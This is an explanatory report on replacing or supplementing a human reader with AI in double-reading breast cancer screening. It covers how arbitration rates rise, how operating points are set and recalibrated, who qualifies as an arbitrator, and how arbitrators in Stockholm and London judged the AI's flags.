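If one reader flags a share *a* of the women, the other flags a share *b*, and a share *c* is flagged by both, the arbitration rate is *a* + *b* − 2*c* under the disagreements-only rule and *a* + *b* − *c* under the every-flag rule. The disagreement rate is at least the difference between the two readers' flag rates. If an AI flags 75 women and a person flags 50, they disagree on at least 25, even if the AI flags every woman the person does.

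These numbers are invented, but they resemble the records of the London centre that arbitrates only disagreements. Warren and colleagues found that the arbitration rate there rose from 3.9% with two human readers to 9.4% with AI as the second reader. Their sensitivity and specificity figures imply that the share of women flagged by both readers fell from about 3.3% to 1.6%, while the share flagged by at least one rose from 7.1% to 10.9%. On this arithmetic, the increase in the two readers' combined flags accounts for about 2 points of the 5.5-point rise, and the reduced overlap between their flags accounts for the rest.

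### Why AI and people flag different women

The clearest evidence on overlap comes from Southern Denmark, where neither of the first two readers sees the other's opinion. Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues (2023), in *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, simulated AI as the first reader of 257,671 mammograms. At one operating point, the AI matched the human first readers' specificity and flagged the same share of women, 2.7%, but the arbitration rate rose from 2.9% to 4.0%. The rise cannot come from more frequent flagging or from the loss of a reader who tended to follow a colleague, so the AI's errors must overlap less with a person's than two people's errors do.

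AI and people also pick out different cancers. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* covers the same region and compares first readers with AI set to the same specificity. The AI flagged 1,156 screen-detected cancers and 117 interval cancers, while the first readers flagged 1,252 and 39. These figures are a poor guide to which reader is better, because people's own recalls determine which cancers count as screen-detected, but they show that the two often flag different women.

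One likely reason is that people compare a mammogram with earlier ones, which much of the current software cannot do. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested Google's software on the records of 115,973 women at five NHS services. The study is part of AIMS (AI in Mammography Screening), as is Warren and colleagues' study. Among women attending for the first time, who have no earlier images, the AI flagged 7.1% and first readers flagged 11.8%. For all other women, the overall figures imply about 6.4% for the AI and 4.5% for first readers. People flag far fewer women when they can check for change, while the AI's rate changes little. With a single operating point, the AI therefore flags fewer women than a person does at first screens and more at later ones.

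Unblinded second readers also tend to follow the first reader's flag, which an AI that reads independently cannot do. The resulting loss of agreement is probably small. If first readers flag 5% of women and agreement on those women falls by about 5 percentage points, as Cooper and colleagues' data suggest, another 0.25% of all women screened would go to arbitration.

Results from the five services in Kelly and colleagues' study are loosely consistent with this pattern. Of the three services that arbitrated only disagreements, one used blinded reading, and its readers agreed on about 40% of the mammograms that either had flagged. At the two with unblinded reading, the figures were 45% and 53%. Three services are too few to separate the effect of blinding from that of other local practices.

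Second readers who can see the first reader's result may be less likely to follow it when it comes from AI than when it comes from a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four French radiologists acted as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. They agreed with the first reader in 93% of readings when that reader was a radiologist and 80% when it was AI. Some of the gap reflects the AI's lower specificity in this test, 71.5% against 84.5% for the human first readers. But second readers were also about twice as likely to overturn a wrong opinion if it came from AI. The sample contained too many cancers for the study to provide an arbitration rate for ordinary screening.

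### The measured changes

Simulations are more reliable for estimating arbitration rates than for estimating how many cancers would be found. Researchers can count disagreements by comparing the AI's flags with human readers' original decisions, without guessing what an arbitrator would have decided. But they must assume that human readers would flag the same women if they knew the other reader was AI.

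*Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (Sharma, Ng and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest increase, with disagreements rising from 3.3% to 12.3% of cases. The researchers simulated replacing one reader with AI on 275,900 mammograms from three English centres and one Hungarian centre. Second readers at these centres could choose to see the first reader's opinion.

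Most of this rise at the English centres came from the AI's operating point. The AI flagged 10% to 11% of women without cancer, while first readers flagged between 2.7% and 5%. At Nottingham, the AI flagged 10.4% and first readers 2.7%, so at least 7.7% of women without cancer would have gone to arbitration even if the AI had flagged everyone the first readers did.

In Hungary, the AI flagged slightly fewer women without cancer than first readers did, 3.9% against 4.6%. The workload savings that Sharma and colleagues report for each centre imply that arbitration rose by about 5 percentage points there, compared with roughly 9 to 12 at the English centres. The rise in Hungary, even though the AI flagged fewer women without cancer, is further evidence that AI and human readers flag different women.

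In the ScreenTrustCAD study, two radiologists and AI read the mammograms of 55,581 women in a working screening service in Stockholm, without seeing each other's results (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, 2023). Any flag led to a consensus discussion. The two radiologists' flags alone would have sent 7.38% of women to discussion, compared with 8.95% for the first radiologist's and the AI's. AuntMinnie's *AI successful in replacing radiologist in double-reading settings* (2024) reports that Dembrower's team also saw more consensus discussions in real-world use after AI had fully replaced one radiologist.

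| Source | Use of AI | Cases arbitrated | Rate without AI | Rate with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Substitution | Disagreements | 3.3% | 12.3% |
| Warren and colleagues, first London centre | Substitution | Disagreements | 3.9% | 9.4% |
| Warren and colleagues, second London centre | Substitution | Every flag | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Elhakim and colleagues, AI matched to first readers' specificity | Substitution | Disagreements | 2.9% | 4.0% |
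| Elhakim and colleagues, AI matched to first readers' sensitivity | Substitution | Disagreements | 2.9% | 5.1% |
| Dembrower and colleagues, Stockholm | Substitution | Every flag | 7.38% | 8.95% |
| Hernström and colleagues, MASAI | Triage | Cases that readers refer | 3.7% | 3.8% |

The arbitration rate in MASAI barely changed because the AI could not send cases to arbitration. Radiologists referred 2,023 cases to consensus meetings in the AI group and 1,958 in the control group. Only 7.2% of mammograms in the AI group scored high enough for a second reading, so two readers seldom had the chance to disagree. The referrals mainly reflect how often a radiologist wanted a colleague's opinion, and that hardly changed even though most mammograms in the AI group were read by one radiologist.

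The supporting-reader design also avoids most of the increase, by having a second person read the disputed cases before any go to arbitration. In the simulation described earlier, 2% of mammograms reached the arbitrators, compared with 13% when AI replaced one of the two readers.

Which reader the AI replaces also affects the number of arbitrations, though less. *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms* (Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues, 2024) repeated the Danish simulation with different software and 249,402 mammograms. Arbitration rose by 0.99 percentage points when AI replaced the first reader and by 1.22 when it replaced the second. The difference may be because second readers in the region were usually more senior and more accurate, so replacing them left the AI paired with the weaker reader.

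In a third version, the AI cleared women with low scores and recalled those with very high scores without any human reading, and two people read only the middle half. Arbitration fell by 0.88 points, partly because no human reader could disagree with the AI about the other cases. Danish national guidelines do not allow a service to replace both readers with AI, so this version is not currently an option.

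### How the local rule changes the increase

Replacing the second reader with AI added 1,267 arbitrations at the first London centre but only 567 at the second, which screened almost as many women. Much of the difference comes from the centres' arbitration rules. The second centre sends a mammogram to arbitration even when both readers flag it, while the first does not. So when AI does not flag a mammogram that two human readers would both have flagged, it adds an arbitration at the first centre but not at the second.

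Applying the every-flag rule to the first centre's flags gives an estimate of the effect of the rule alone. The centre's arbitration rate would have risen by 53%, from 7.1% to 10.9%, instead of by 142% as it did under its actual rule.

Readers' habits explain some of the remaining difference. The AI performed similarly at both centres, but at the second it replaced a reader who already flagged many cases. Arbitration increased less there, but the rate with AI was still higher than at the first centre, 13.8% against 9.4%.

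The rule also affects which cases arbitrators see. At the first centre, both readers flagged about 390 fewer women when one of the readers was AI. Two people would have recalled these women without further discussion, but when the AI and a person disagree, an arbitrator could clear them.

A service cannot predict its increase in arbitrations from its arbitration rule alone, because services with the same rule vary widely. In Kelly and colleagues' study, two services arbitrated every flagged case, but their arbitration rates before AI were 12.1% and 5.6%. Across all five services, replacing the second reader with AI raised arbitrations by 60%, from 7,740 to 12,408, but that figure combines services with two different rules and several local habits. A service planning to use AI would get a better estimate by running the software on its own recent mammograms and counting the disagreements.

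### Choosing an operating point

A service can set an AI to flag a chosen share of women, such as 4%, at least on a given set of mammograms, which is hard to do with human readers. Small changes in the setting can add many arbitrations. In the first Danish simulation, the software scored mammograms from 0 to 10. Lowering the operating point from 9.71 to 9.57 raised the share of women the AI flagged from 2.7% to 4.0% and added about 3,000 arbitrations. The simulated service found 33 more cancers, about one for every 90 extra arbitrations, and its final recall rate rose from 2.7% to 3.3%.

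These cancer and recall figures are less certain than the arbitration counts because Elhakim and colleagues had to simulate arbitration where the real service had held none. They assumed the same accuracy as the region's real arbitrators. They also chose both operating points using the same mammograms they tested them on, so the AI's flag rate matched its target more closely than it would in a new population.

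### Recalibration in London

Kelly and colleagues studied this problem in live use between November 2023 and February 2024, when Google's software processed new mammograms at 12 sites run by the two London services. The analysis included 9,266 cases. The software ran in the background and did not affect anyone's care. The team had set its operating points using older mammograms from the same services, prioritizing finding cancers over avoiding false alarms.

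After about two weeks, the team found that the AI was flagging far more women than intended. The team then changed the AI's operating points and began a new monitoring period.

| London service | AI, initial setting | First readers, same period | AI, adjusted setting | First readers, same period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (arbitrates disagreements) | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Second (arbitrates every flag) | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

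Because the AI recalled nobody, these figures are flagging rates, although the paper calls them recall rates. If the first service had used the AI in live screening at its initial setting, at least 7.5% of women would have gone to arbitration (11.3% minus 3.8%), even if the larger flagged group had included everyone in the smaller one.

The team aimed to keep the AI's flag rate no more than 2 percentage points above the first reader's, and the predicted arbitration rate below 2.5 times the rate with two human readers. After the adjustment, the first service just met the flag-rate target. The second missed it, with a gap of 5.3 points, partly because its first readers were flagging fewer women than before.

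The arbitration target of 2.5 times the original rate was loose. The increase from 3.9% to 9.4% in Warren and colleagues' study, a factor of 2.4, would have met it. At the second centre, the target would have allowed arbitration for 28% of all women screened, but even at the initial setting the AI and the first reader together flagged no more than 17.6%. A limit set as a multiple may therefore constrain a service that arbitrates only disagreements but have no effect on one that arbitrates every flag. A weekly cap on cases would be easier to relate to the number of arbitrators available.

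The team used flag rates to guide the adjustment because it could not yet judge the AI by the cancers it found. The whole test included only 73 screen-detected cancers, and interval cancers would take years to appear. Flag rates are quick to measure, but they fluctuate from week to week as the mix of women changes. The first service had 1,358 cases before the adjustment, so chance could have moved the AI's flag rate there by one or two percentage points, but not by enough to explain the gap.

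### Why the flag rate drifted

Kelly and colleagues suspect several causes. The initial setting was based on data from around 2016, and the services had since introduced new equipment. In the earlier, retrospective part of the study, the AI flagged 10.9% of mammograms from a newer Hologic machine and 6.3% of those from an older model. Human readers had also changed, particularly at the second service, where they now flagged fewer women without cancer. This widened the gap with the AI even though the software had not changed. Cancers also made up a larger share of cases after the adjustment than before it.

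The software still ranked mammograms well. Its area under the curve was 0.98 in both the old and the new data. This is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen breast with cancer a higher score than one without. The matching values suggest that scores had shifted upwards without becoming much less informative, and a new operating point can correct that kind of drift. But the live test included so few cancers that a modest loss of accuracy could have gone unnoticed.

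Larger changes in the images may require the maker to retrain the software. This product may perform less well on Siemens machines. According to Warren and colleagues, these make up 16% of the machines in the NHS programme but supplied only 0.9% of the images used in training. Warren and colleagues also cite an earlier case in which a manufacturer's software upgrade altered an AI's performance, so a service may need to check its operating point even if it keeps the same machines.

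ScreenTrustCAD instead set its operating point by cancer detection. Before the trial, Dembrower and colleagues used 6,625 older examinations to find the score at which one radiologist plus AI would detect 2% more cancers than two radiologists. They kept that setting throughout the trial, and detection rose by 4%, from 250 cancers to 261, although the paper's discussion gives the increase as 6%. Dembrower and colleagues conclude that a setting based on old data may not be enough, and that a service may need to recalibrate repeatedly.

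The trial's result is weak evidence of miscalibration, because the difference between a 2% and a 4% gain is about six cancers. After more than 14 months of screening, the 95% confidence interval still ran from no gain to a 9% gain. A service with a similar detection target would need at least as long to learn whether it had met the target, but its arbitrators would notice a badly set operating point within weeks.

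## Who arbitrates, and what experience they need

AI brings extra arbitrations, which need qualified arbitrators. The UK has published requirements for arbitrators and lets suitably experienced radiographers do the job. Radiologists arbitrate in the Swedish, Danish and German services that have tested or adopted AI, though the services choose them in different ways.

### The UK's requirements

Hackney and colleagues explain that until 2016, only a doctor could arbitrate alone or lead a consensus meeting in the NHS programme. Specially trained radiographers had been reading mammograms since about 2000. PHE Screening's *New breast screening guidance enables radiographers to get involved in arbitration* (2016) then announced that a radiographer with the right skills and experience could take either role. PHE Screening, the part of Public Health England that led the programme, hoped this would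 ease bottlenecks caused by shortages of reading staff.

Public Health England's *Guidance on who can undertake arbitration* (2016) set stricter requirements for arbitrators than for ordinary readers. It recommended more than 5,000 readings a year, including 1,500 as first reader, and more than two years in breast screening. A new consultant radiologist could instead count more than 5,000 readings done during training. Arbitrators also had to take full part in assessment clinics, where recalled women have their tests, and review their own results, including interval cancers. The service's director of screening approved each arbitrator.

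The clinic requirement makes sense because a reader who sees the test results learns which suspicious areas usually turn out to be harmless. Public Health England pointed out that an arbitrator cannot find a cancer that no reader has flagged, but can prevent unnecessary recalls. It also considered that the skills needed do not depend on the arbitrator's profession. All of this rested on expert opinion, not on studies comparing arbitrators.

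The government has since withdrawn the 2016 document, but later sources contain similar requirements. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (De Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) cites NHS England's 2023 guidance on image reading as requiring arbitrators to have at least two years' experience. *Guidance on reporting breast images from home* gives a minimum of 5,000 readings a year for every reader. *Implementing remote image reading in the NHS Breast Screening Programme* lists taking part in arbitration or consensus among the duties of all image readers. Together, these rules suggest that a new reader may join a group discussion but not settle a case alone.

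The radiographers who read mammograms in England are either consultants or advanced practitioners, and the consultants are more likely to qualify as arbitrators. According to *Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic practice*, updated in September 2024, consultant radiographers work autonomously and must be skilled in assessing recalled women as well as in reading images. Advanced practitioners work under supervision and are not required to have assessment skills. A rule that arbitrators must help run assessment clinics therefore favours consultant radiographers, and there are few of them. *Optimum screening mammography reading volumes* (2021), a study of 759 English readers, included 79 consultant radiographers and 235 advanced practitioners. Opening arbitration to radiographers may therefore add fewer arbitrators than the number of radiographer readers suggests.

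The 2016 guidance also seems to have had little immediate effect. Hackney surveyed English screening units in *Are there characteristics associated with higher performing breast units* (2021) and concluded that the guidance had made minimal difference to those that replied.

### Sweden, Denmark and Germany

At Capio Sankt Göran, the Stockholm hospital that ran ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists discuss each flagged case. Dembrower and colleagues say that the hospital follows Sweden's national screening guidelines and has no rule for choosing the pair, so whoever is available takes part. Either radiologist may or may not have read the mammogram earlier. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* used Swedish screening records from a service where two radiologists also decided together.

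In the Capital Region of Denmark, two breast radiologists meet to discuss a disagreement or bring in a third experienced colleague, according to the University of Copenhagen. The process is the same whether two radiologists disagree or a radiologist disagrees with the AI.

In Germany, a designated lead also takes part in arbitration. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) studied 15,356 women at a screening unit with six sites. Two radiologists and AI read each mammogram independently, and a suspicious result from any of them sent the case to a consensus conference. Two readers and a programme director attended the conference and could see the AI's result.

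A fixed lead can learn the habits of all the unit's readers and apply a consistent standard, but every extra case takes that person's time. The radiologists flagged 1,403 cases for the conference, and the AI's flags raised the total to 2,264, an increase of 61%. If AI had replaced one of the radiologists, the conference would have had 1,848 cases, 32% more than with two human readers. A service that lets any experienced radiologist arbitrate can spread such an increase across its staff.

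### When one of the original readers is AI

In some services, the two readers first try to resolve their disagreement themselves, an option that ECIBC, the European Commission's breast cancer initiative, also describes. Hackney and colleagues cite a Dutch study in which discussion between the two readers resolved 45% of disagreements, leaving 55% for a panel.

That first step works differently when AI replaces a reader, because the AI cannot discuss the case. Depending on the product, it can show a score or outline a suspicious area, but it cannot explain its result or revise it when the other reader points out an earlier image. If the service left the decision to the remaining reader, the person who had just judged a mammogram normal would decide whether to dismiss the AI's flag, and no second person would see the case.

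A service that has relied on its two readers to settle disagreements will therefore need to bring in someone else. The remaining reader could join the discussion, which would save a colleague's time, but might defend their own first opinion. Public Health England's guidance calls a lone arbitrator a third reader, which implies someone new to the case, but it has no rule on whether the original readers may sit on a panel. It was written before services had to consider AI as one of the readers.

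### Who arbitrated in the AI studies

The main studies of AI used well-qualified people, nearly all of them radiologists.

| Source | Who settled cases | Experience and yearly readings |
|---|---|---|
| Warren and colleagues, London | Pairs from a group of 18 radiologists and 4 consultant radiographers | 3 to 36 years (mean 13.5); 2,300 to 15,000 readings (mean 6,000) |
| Dembrower and colleagues, Stockholm | Pairs from a group of 11 radiologists | 5 to 32 years (median 17) |
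| Lång and colleagues, Skåne | Pairs of radiologists at a unit with 16 | 14 had more than 5 years; 12 read at least 5,000 |
| Lehnen and colleagues, Germany | Two readers and a programme director | The unit's ten readers were certified screening radiologists |
| University of Copenhagen, Capital Region | Two radiologists, or a third as well | Experienced breast radiologists |

All 22 London readers had NHS accreditation, but only one had used AI before. At least one read well under the NHS minimum of 5,000 mammograms a year. The sessions took place outside working hours. Warren and colleagues did not assign fixed pairs, so readers arbitrated with whoever else was free, as they would in an ordinary service.

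Every London arbitration involved two people, but 13 of the 46 English centres described earlier used a single third reader. The results are therefore less certain to apply at those centres, where one person might dismiss more or fewer of the AI's flags than a pair would.

### Who may read alone

Under triage, a radiologist who reads a mammogram alone has a similar responsibility, because no arbitrator checks an all-clear. In MASAI, therefore, only radiologists with more than two years of experience in breast imaging could read from the single-reading list. Lång and colleagues report that this excluded one of the unit's 16 radiologists.

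The rule was based on years of experience, not the number of mammograms read each year. Three of the radiologists read between 1,000 and 3,000 mammograms a year and another read about 700, all far below the UK minimum. At most one of these four could have had too few years of experience, so the rule allowed at least three of them to read alone.

The Capital Region of Denmark was stricter. Lauritzen and colleagues report that one of 19 senior, full-time breast radiologists read each low-scoring mammogram. Both programmes got good results from triage, but with readers many services would struggle to recruit. A service that adopts AI because it has too few experienced radiologists may have to leave more of the single reading to newer staff, and neither programme's results show how well that would work.

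### Reading volume and accuracy

The largest study of reading volume in England is *Optimum screening mammography reading volumes*, which used routine records of 6.1 million women screened between April 2014 and March 2017. It related the number of mammograms each person read to the accuracy of their readings as first reader. It left out second readings because many second readers could see a colleague's opinion.

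| Mammograms read per year | Women flagged | Share of flagged women with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 5.8% | 12.9% |
| 5,000 | 5.3% | 14.4% |
| 10,000 | 4.5% | 17.0% |
| 15,000 | 3.8% | 19.9% |

Busier readers raised fewer false alarms and found cancers at nearly the same rate as other readers, about 7.6 per 1,000 women. Services want this from an arbitrator, so it is reasonable to prefer readers with high volumes. But practice may not be the cause, since services may give more work to readers who are already accurate, and the study could not adjust for years of experience.

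Its figures also show that, in practice, people can work as readers without always meeting the 5,000 minimum. Of the 759 readers, 322 (42%) averaged fewer than 5,000 readings a year, though some may have worked for only part of the three years.

Studies elsewhere mostly agree that reading volume affects false alarms more than cancer detection. In a Norwegian study of 2.4 million readings by 121 radiologists, results were best at 4,000 to 10,000 readings a year, and cancer detection tended to decline above that range. In Quebec, radiologists who read at least 4,000 mammograms a year were 32% more accurate than those who read 500 to 999, mainly because they raised fewer false alarms. A Scottish study found no effect of volume, but it had only 37 readers.

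All of these studies measured ordinary reading. Arbitrators face a more difficult mix of cases and usually know what the earlier readers thought. In Warren and colleagues' study, about 7% of arbitrations concerned women who had cancer or were diagnosed with it by the end of the next round, a far higher share than among all women screened. A reader who is good at finding the few suspicious mammograms in a long list may not be as good at judging which suspicious ones are likely to show cancer.

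### Experience and profession

There is less evidence on experience. In the Dutch study *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, eight radiologists read in 28 pairings. Two specialised breast radiologists found 25 of the 37 cancers that only the second reader detected. Those two also had the highest sensitivity when double reading, 77.0% and 70.7%, compared with a mean of 68.6%. Specialisation seems to matter, but two people are too few to show whether training, experience or individual talent made the difference.

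A less experienced team may also create more work for its arbitrators. Sewell, McNeil and Savaridas, in *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology Annual Scientific Meeting*, compared two 12-month periods, five years apart, at a Scottish clinic for women with symptoms. An experienced team disagreed on 36 of 4,654 mammograms (0.8%) in the first period, and a less experienced team disagreed on 92 of 3,738 (2.5%) in the second. Other things may have changed between the two periods, and clinics for women with symptoms differ from screening. Still, a service that introduces AI while taking on new readers should expect both changes to add to its arbitrations.

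Readers' relative experience affects how independent their opinions are. De Vries, Staff and colleagues studied 83,265 screening mammograms in north-east Scotland, where 11 readers formed 81 pairings and second readers could look up the first reader's opinion and identity. Second readers agreed more often with first readers more experienced than themselves. Pairs that agreed more often did not find more or fewer cancers, although the study did not count interval cancers and the estimates for many pairs were imprecise.

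If the same thing happens in arbitration, when a senior and a junior reader are paired, the senior may in effect decide alone. The London pairs could easily have been this unequal, since the readers had between 3 and 36 years of experience and paired up based on their working patterns. An AI opinion may have a similar influence. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong AI advice swayed radiologists at every level of experience, especially the inexperienced.

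*Optimum screening mammography reading volumes* found similar cancer detection among radiologists, consultant radiographers and advanced practitioners. Consultant radiographers had about 10% higher odds of flagging a woman than radiologists did, while advanced practitioners did not differ from radiologists. Training does not easily explain this pattern, because consultant radiographers have more of it than advanced practitioners. The study suggests, as supposition, that their extra responsibility may make them more cautious. The difference is not a strong reason to keep consultant radiographers out of arbitration, though a service could reasonably check how often they recall women.

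Hackney compared all 80 English screening units and found no difference in average recall rates by the profession of the person who arbitrated or led the consensus meeting. This is somewhat reassuring, but a unit's recall rate also depends on its readers, its equipment and the women it screens, which could hide a moderate difference between arbitrators.

### One arbitrator or several

Hackney also found no difference in recall or in the detection of small cancers between units with different forms of arbitration. This again compared whole units, and in their earlier review Hackney and colleagues found no study that directly compared a lone third reader with a group.

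Some of the older studies in that review offer limited evidence, but their results conflict. In a Dutch experiment with test cases, readers who settled disagreements by consensus referred 73.8% of cases for further tests, compared with 52.7% when an arbitrator decided. In English screening data published in 1998, however, consensus was associated with lower recall. Services that used arbitrators found more small invasive cancers at repeat screens, 1.18 times the expected number compared with 1.00 for those that used consensus. Both studies date from when mammograms were read on film, and decisions in the experiment did not affect real patients.

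Results for lone arbitrators vary. Compared with recalling every woman whom either reader flagged, arbitration by a third reader cut recalls by 18% in one Dutch study and by 41% in an Italian one. The Italian arbitrator had more than 30 years of experience, but the study lasted only four months and depended on this one person. Unusually, the service recalled all the flagged women whatever the arbitrator decided, so the researchers could learn what tests showed in the women whom the arbitrator would have dismissed.

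The evidence is better for combining opinions that people have formed separately. In one study with a fixed set of mammograms, researchers pooled the votes of several readers without letting them talk. Larger groups found more cancers and raised fewer false alarms, and even small groups did better than individuals. Discussion can remove this advantage if one person dominates. Arbitrators could guard against this by each recording an opinion before the discussion starts, though nobody appears to have tested this with AI as one of the original readers.

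### The comparison that is missing

No AI study appears to have compared types of arbitrator. The Swedish studies always used pairs of radiologists, and the German one always used two readers and a director. Warren and colleagues included both radiologists and radiographers and recorded which pair decided each batch of cases, but they do not report accuracy by profession, experience or yearly volume. Comparing their two centres would not isolate the effect of profession, because all four radiographers worked at the second centre, which also had a different arbitration rule and different equipment.

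Simulations cannot fill the gap because they involve no new arbitration. Sharma and colleagues, for instance, reused the original arbitrators' decision when there was one. Otherwise, they settled the case with the opinion of the original second reader, whom the AI was meant to replace.

The closest comparison comes from services that used AI as an extra reader. In Hungary, according to Lehnen and colleagues, a single radiologist reviewed the cases that only the AI had flagged. In GEMINI, two or three senior readers reviewed such cases together. But the two evaluations also gave reviewers different instructions and screened different populations of women, so their results do not show which arrangement works better.

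A useful study would take disputed mammograms that already have years of follow-up and give the same ones to lone arbitrators and to pairs. It would vary the arbitrators' experience and profession, and sometimes include the original human reader. For each arrangement, it would need to measure staff time and count the interval and next-round cancers caught, as well as recalls and screen-detected cancers.

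Such a study would have to be large. In Warren and colleagues' sample of 45,602 women, the first reader or the AI flagged only about 124 women with interval or next-round cancers. Dividing them between two types of arbitrator would leave about 62 each, too few to detect anything but a large difference. Having both types judge every case would avoid splitting the sample, and including more screening centres would provide more cases.

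### Training to arbitrate with AI

Google, the AI's maker, gave the London readers brief training because a supplier would do so in a live service. It was a 10-minute video and 100 example cases from another screening centre. For each case, readers could see the AI's decision, whether the woman had cancer, and where the cancer was. The research team then ran a 28-case pilot, mainly to let the readers practise with the viewing software and to check the study's procedures.

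A hundred cases is enough to show readers what the AI's marks look like, but probably not enough to teach them when to trust those marks. At the rate of cancer in the study's own arbitrations, 100 cases would include about seven women with cancer. A training set can include more cancers, but that gives readers a misleading impression of how often a flag is right. By the end of the study, readers had averaged about 480 arbitrations involving AI each. Warren and colleagues suggest that telling readers which women turned out to have cancer could help them interpret the AI's flags, particularly on mammograms where it marks several areas.

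The radiologists in Stockholm had more support. They attended a workshop on the AI's scores and image markings, and Dembrower, who led the trial and was one of the 11 radiologists, then trained colleagues on the job. They could ask Dembrower when the AI flagged something puzzling. But this also meant that an investigator who knew the software well influenced how the others used it, which another hospital could not easily copy.

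England's rules already require readers to have training for any new task, and their annual appraisals cover recall rates and cancers found. But *Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic practice* does not mention AI, so it does not specify how many cases an arbitrator should practise on or what feedback they should get afterwards. A service could start by adding AI disagreements to the interval cancer reviews its readers already attend. Arbitrators would then see some of the cancers that the AI had flagged and they had dismissed, though often only years later.

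## What arbitrators decided when AI and human readers disagreed

Two studies, in Stockholm and London, recorded how experienced readers judged the extra cases that AI sends to arbitration. In both, the arbitrators overruled most of the AI's flags, so the extra flags did not lead to extra recalls. The London researchers also knew which women later developed cancer, and found that the arbitrators had overruled most of the AI's flags on cancers that double reading had missed.

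### Three readers for every mammogram in Stockholm

ScreenTrustCAD ran at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital from April 2021 to June 2022 and covered 55,581 women aged 40 to 74. It excluded women with breast implants because nobody had validated the software for them. Two radiologists and the AI read each mammogram independently, and any flag led to a discussion between two radiologists. These arbitrators knew the first two radiologists' conclusions and could see the AI's score for the whole examination, as well as an outline and score for each area it had marked.

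Arbitrators reviewed 6,002 women and recalled 1,716, of whom 414 had a biopsy and 269 had cancer. Because two radiologists and the AI had read every woman's mammograms, Dembrower and colleagues could estimate what different combinations of readers would have achieved. To estimate the results of replacing the second radiologist with AI, they counted the women flagged by the first radiologist or the AI and ignored those flagged only by the second radiologist.

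| Readers | Women flagged | Recalled after arbitration | Cancers found | Positive predictive value of recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 | 15.3% |
| First radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 | 16.8% |
| AI only | 3,162 | 861 | 246 | 28.6% |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 | 15.7% |

With AI as one of the two readers, 868 more women went to arbitration, yet 73 fewer came back for tests and the service found 11 more cancers. Substitution easily met the trial's standard for non-inferiority, which allowed a loss of up to 15% of the cancers that two radiologists would find. The team chose that margin because an earlier study had found a gap of the same size between the most and least sensitive quarters of radiologists.

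Replacing the second radiologist with AI could increase flags while reducing recalls because the arbitrators would discuss different women. They would no longer discuss the 1,030 women whom only that radiologist had flagged. The arbitrators recalled 160 of these women and found 8 cancers. They would instead discuss 1,898 women whom only the AI had flagged. The arbitrators recalled 87 of these women and found 19 cancers. The women flagged only by the AI therefore took up more of the arbitrators' time, but the arbitrators recalled about half as many of them and found more than twice as many cancers.

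These estimates could be biased in the AI's favour. When the AI and the second radiologist had both flagged a mammogram, the arbitrators knew about both flags. If the AI had really replaced the second radiologist, they would have seen only the AI's flag and might have dismissed it. The trial's results still count any cancer found in such a case as detected by the first radiologist and the AI.

The problem is much larger for the estimate of AI as the only reader, which suggests that a service could find almost as many cancers with 47% fewer recalls. At least one radiologist had also flagged 227 of the 246 cancers in that estimate, and only 19 women with cancer were recalled on the AI's flag alone. The trial therefore provides little evidence about how arbitrators would decide if they had only the AI's opinion.

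The hospital's later results offer some reassurance about replacing a reader with AI. *Lunit to Present Studies on AI Screening* (Imaging Technology News, 2025) covers more than 193,000 examinations there, from before and after the hospital paired AI with a single radiologist. It reports higher detection of invasive cancer and fewer unnecessary recalls with AI, so arbitrators in the live service apparently did not dismiss enough AI flags to cancel the benefit. But this is an announcement from the AI's maker summarizing a before-and-after comparison, and it does not separate arbitrators' decisions by whether the AI or the radiologist raised the flag.

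### Whose flags led to recall

The trial team published that breakdown for the original study in *Radiology* in March 2025. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* gives the results for 54,991 of the women. The last column of the table is the share of women recalled multiplied by the share of recalled women who had cancer.

| Who flagged the mammogram | Share recalled | Share of recalled women with cancer | Cancers found per 100 flags |
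|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 0.5 |
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 1.0 |
| Both radiologists, not AI | 57.2% | 2.5% | 1.4 |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 10 |
| Both radiologists and AI | 82.6% | 34.2% | 28 |

The later analysis includes only 590 fewer women than the original, but about 500 fewer flags and 368 fewer recalls. Almost all the missing flags came from radiologists, since the number of AI-only flags hardly changed (1,886 compared with 1,898). The team may have left out women who had reported a lump, whom radiologists would tend to flag whatever the images showed. That would make the comparison fairer, because the AI had no information about symptoms.

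Women flagged by one radiologist were about three times as likely to be recalled as women flagged by the AI. Yet among the women recalled, those flagged by the AI were more than six times as likely to have cancer as those flagged by one radiologist. The researchers concluded that radiologists rely less on AI than on each other, and that the trial may therefore underestimate what AI could contribute.

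### Whether the arbitrators were too strict with AI

The high predictive value of the AI's flags is weaker evidence for this conclusion than it looks, because stricter arbitration raises predictive value even if the flags are no better. If arbitrators recall only the few women whose mammograms look most suspicious, a larger share of those recalled will have cancer.

A stricter standard could account for only part of the rise in predictive value from 3.4% to 22% in the trial. If the arbitrators had been as strict with single radiologists as they were with the AI, they would have recalled 4.6% of the 1,858 women in that group, or about 85 women instead of 264. Even if those 85 had included all 9 of the women found to have cancer, the predictive value would have been 11%.

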